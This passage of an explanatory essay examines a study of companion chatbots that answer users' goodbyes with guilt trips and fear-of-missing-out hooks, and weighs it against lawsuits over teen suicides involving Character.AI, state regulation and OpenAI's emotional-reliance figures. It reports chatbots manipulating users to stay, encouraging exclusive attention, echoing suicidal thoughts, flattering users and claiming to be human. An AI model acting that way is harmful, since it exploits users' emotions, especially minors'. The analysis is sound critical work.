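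De Freitas and his colleagues did not examine the facts of either case, and their audit gives no reason to single out the two companies being sued. Of the five apps that used the tactics, Character.AI and Chai had the lowest rates. PolyBuzz and Talkie used them more than twice as often as Character.AI, but neither is a defendant in the lawsuits described here. How often an app manipulates users who say goodbye seems to be a poor guide to whether its maker is sued.

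The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a later case against the company, summarises Garcia's allegations. A chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character had sexual conversations with her son, encouraged him to engage only with it and echoed his suicidal thoughts. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without it. The demand for exclusive attention resembles emotional neglect, the tactic in which a chatbot claims to need the user, but the other allegations have little to do with farewells. An audit of replies to farewells such as "I think I'll log off now" cannot show whether months of such conversations contributed to his death.

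Other families sued in Texas in December 2024, and in Colorado and New York in September 2025, a few weeks after the paper appeared. One Colorado case concerns Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13. *60 Minutes* reported that she had mentioned her intention 55 times in her chats and that the app never alerted her parents. De Freitas's earlier research on how companion apps respond to users in crisis is more relevant to that allegation than the farewell study.

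In the same week, a parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI chatbots had subjected their son to months of "sexual exploitation, emotional abuse and manipulation". De Freitas and his co-authors also write of manipulation, but they use the word for an app's single reply to a user's goodbye.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the courts that they had agreed to settle the families' suits in all four states, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. A trial might have brought out internal documents on whether the company wanted its characters to resist goodbyes, the behaviour the study examined.

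### Kentucky's case

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders the day after the settlements. It was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reported that the company said it was disappointed Coleman had chosen to sue after months of regular communication.

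The factual allegations in Coleman's complaint never mention De Freitas's paper, though it seems relevant to his case. He accuses the company of "psychological manipulation" and sues partly under a consumer protection law that bans unfair and deceptive practices, so he does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a death. He relies on risk assessments and a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and on a health advisory from the American Psychological Association. He also cites a student survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology and many news reports. His lawyers may not have known of the paper, or may have preferred evidence about teenagers. The complaint's many references to "De Freitas" are to Daniel De Freitas, one of Character.AI's founders.

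Coleman argues that Character.AI is responsible for whatever its chatbots write, because it controls the model, its training and its filters. He needs this argument to get around Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. If a court accepted it, the audit would be more useful to plaintiffs, because a lawyer could treat each of the 53 manipulative replies from Character.AI as the company's own conduct, no matter who wrote the character.

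### Limits on minors, and a bankruptcy

Character.AI tightened its rules several times while the lawsuits were under way. On the day Garcia sued, it announced a notice for users who had spent an hour in one session, along with other safety measures. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Teenagers could still use a feature called Stories, so Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* slightly overstates the change when it describes it as a ban on minors' access to the company's chatbots. Coleman alleges that children can also get back into ordinary chats by entering a false birth date.

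The ban keeps teenagers whom the age check detects out of the kind of conversation in which a chatbot could plead with them to stay. This does more to prevent manipulative farewells than an hourly notice could, but there is no evidence that the study prompted the ban.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes the company's explanation, which includes "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The same article dates Garcia's settlement to 2025, a year too early. De Freitas's study found that some manipulative farewells make people want to quit an app or sue its maker, but the bankruptcy is weak support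 for that finding because the lawsuits concerned harm to children and the company also had trouble making money.

On 2 December the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. Under-18s' accounts will not pass to the new owner. Adults will keep their characters and chat histories, and the announcement mentions no change to how the characters respond when users say goodbye.

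### Public Citizen's use of the study

Public Citizen's January 2026 report, *Counterfeit Companionship*, is the clearest attempt to connect the study with the deaths. The consumer advocacy group presents the farewells as an "egregious example" of manipulative design. A few paragraphs later, it lists eleven suicides that it says people have attributed to chatbots, starting with those of Setzer and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

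Public Citizen summarises the audit better than most news outlets did. It gives the figure as 37.4% and refers to "interactions" instead of real farewells, although it makes the common mistake of applying the percentage to all six apps. Its account of the experiments is weaker. It reports that users felt compelled by politeness to stay, and that the products are "apparently designed to exploit" this. Many participants did reply politely, but the researchers did not test whether politeness explained the extra engagement. Public Citizen leaves out curiosity, an explanation they did test. Like several news outlets, it also treats the experiments as evidence about the commercial apps.

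The group does not claim that manipulative farewells contributed to any of the deaths, but a reader could easily make that connection. Its underlying argument, which is more reasonable, is that companies that earn money from engagement have a motive to neglect users' interests, and that pleas to stay are one sign that they do. The deaths would support this argument only if the pursuit of engagement had helped to cause them, which the farewell study cannot establish. The study is even less relevant to Raine's death, because the audit did not include ChatGPT.

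### Would the new rules stop a chatbot from pleading?

De Freitas and his co-authors note that adolescents make up a large share of users and may be more vulnerable than adults. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. But the experiments were on adults, so they don't show whether guilt trips or appeals to the fear of missing out would keep teenagers chatting for longer than they kept adults.

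In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters and how they limit harm to children. Those questions are broad enough to cover chatbots' pleas for users to stay, but the FTC's announcement did not mention such pleas. In December, 42 state attorneys general urged technology companies to do more about delusional replies and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them.

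California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law has no rule on how a chatbot may answer a goodbye. Legislators had considered the broader problem before De Freitas published his figures. An early draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators dropped that wording.

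Most of the state bills introduced since then also rely on disclosure, although Luria objects that people respond socially to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Karpas illustrates that objection with the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy that "died" if its owner neglected it. Children and adults grew attached to it though they knew it was not alive.

The farewell experiments support Luria more directly than the toy does. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be chatting with an AI companion, and the tactics still delayed them. But the researchers did not test a reminder at the moment of goodbye, which might have more effect than being told fifteen minutes earlier.

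There is still a case for disclosure, especially for children. In the advisory Coleman cites, the American Psychological Association warns that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding, and are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's intentions. Common Sense Media also found that some Character.AI chatbots claimed to be real, contradicting the app's disclaimer. A rule against such claims would at least stop companies from undermining their own warnings.

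Disclosure rules are also easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative farewells would be. An inspector can check whether a reminder appears every three hours, but would have to judge whether a borderline reply such as "You're leaving already?" is manipulative. Such a ban would need a definition that companies could apply to millions of characters. Legislators could start with the clearest cases, such as a chatbot that says it will suffer if the user leaves, but that would miss the FOMO hook, which is perhaps the hardest tactic to define.

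### ChatGPT and emotional reliance

De Freitas and his co-authors left ChatGPT out of their audit because they wanted to study apps that companies market as emotional relationships. But their paper appeared in August 2025, the same month as a public dispute over people's attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and users who had grown fond of the older model protested. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

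In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that year. It also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. Automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of good behaviour. The company said it would make emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models.

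These figures concern people who may be giving up other relationships for a chatbot. They don't measure what ChatGPT does when someone tries to leave, and there seems to be no comparable audit of how general assistants respond to goodbyes. The researchers' method would need some changes to test these assistants. An assistant that answered "goodbye" by offering to draft one more email might count as using a FOMO hook, even if the user found the offer helpful. A test of four exchanges could also miss the worst behaviour, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

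Public Citizen cites a study by OpenAI and MIT that is more relevant to reliance on ChatGPT. Nearly 1,000 people took part for four weeks, and those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as the other way round.

### Grief after an update

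De Freitas's later research on grief deals with ChatGPT directly. In September 2026, Boles reported that De Freitas and his colleagues had analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update, in February 2023, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. ChatGPT's update was the switch to GPT-5, which reportedly made the chatbot's replies colder and less flattering.

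The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The larger rise for Replika fits the idea that people form closer bonds with a chatbot sold as a companion. But the updates also differed, since Replika removed a feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. A negative post may also be a complaint about a worse product, so the posts about loss are better evidence of attachment than the overall change in mood. De Freitas cautions that the study measured language, not clinical symptoms, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

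Even so, the results suggest that the 2025 paper's distinction between companions and assistants is less clear in practice. Some people become attached to ChatGPT although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, and they might find it hard to leave if it asked them to stay. The grief study can't show whether ChatGPT does this, because it only examined what happens when a company takes a chatbot away from its users.

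It also shows a problem for OpenAI that the farewell study does not raise. Making a chatbot less warm may reduce reliance in the long run, but it can hurt the people who already depend on it, whereas stopping it from guilt-tripping people does them little harm.
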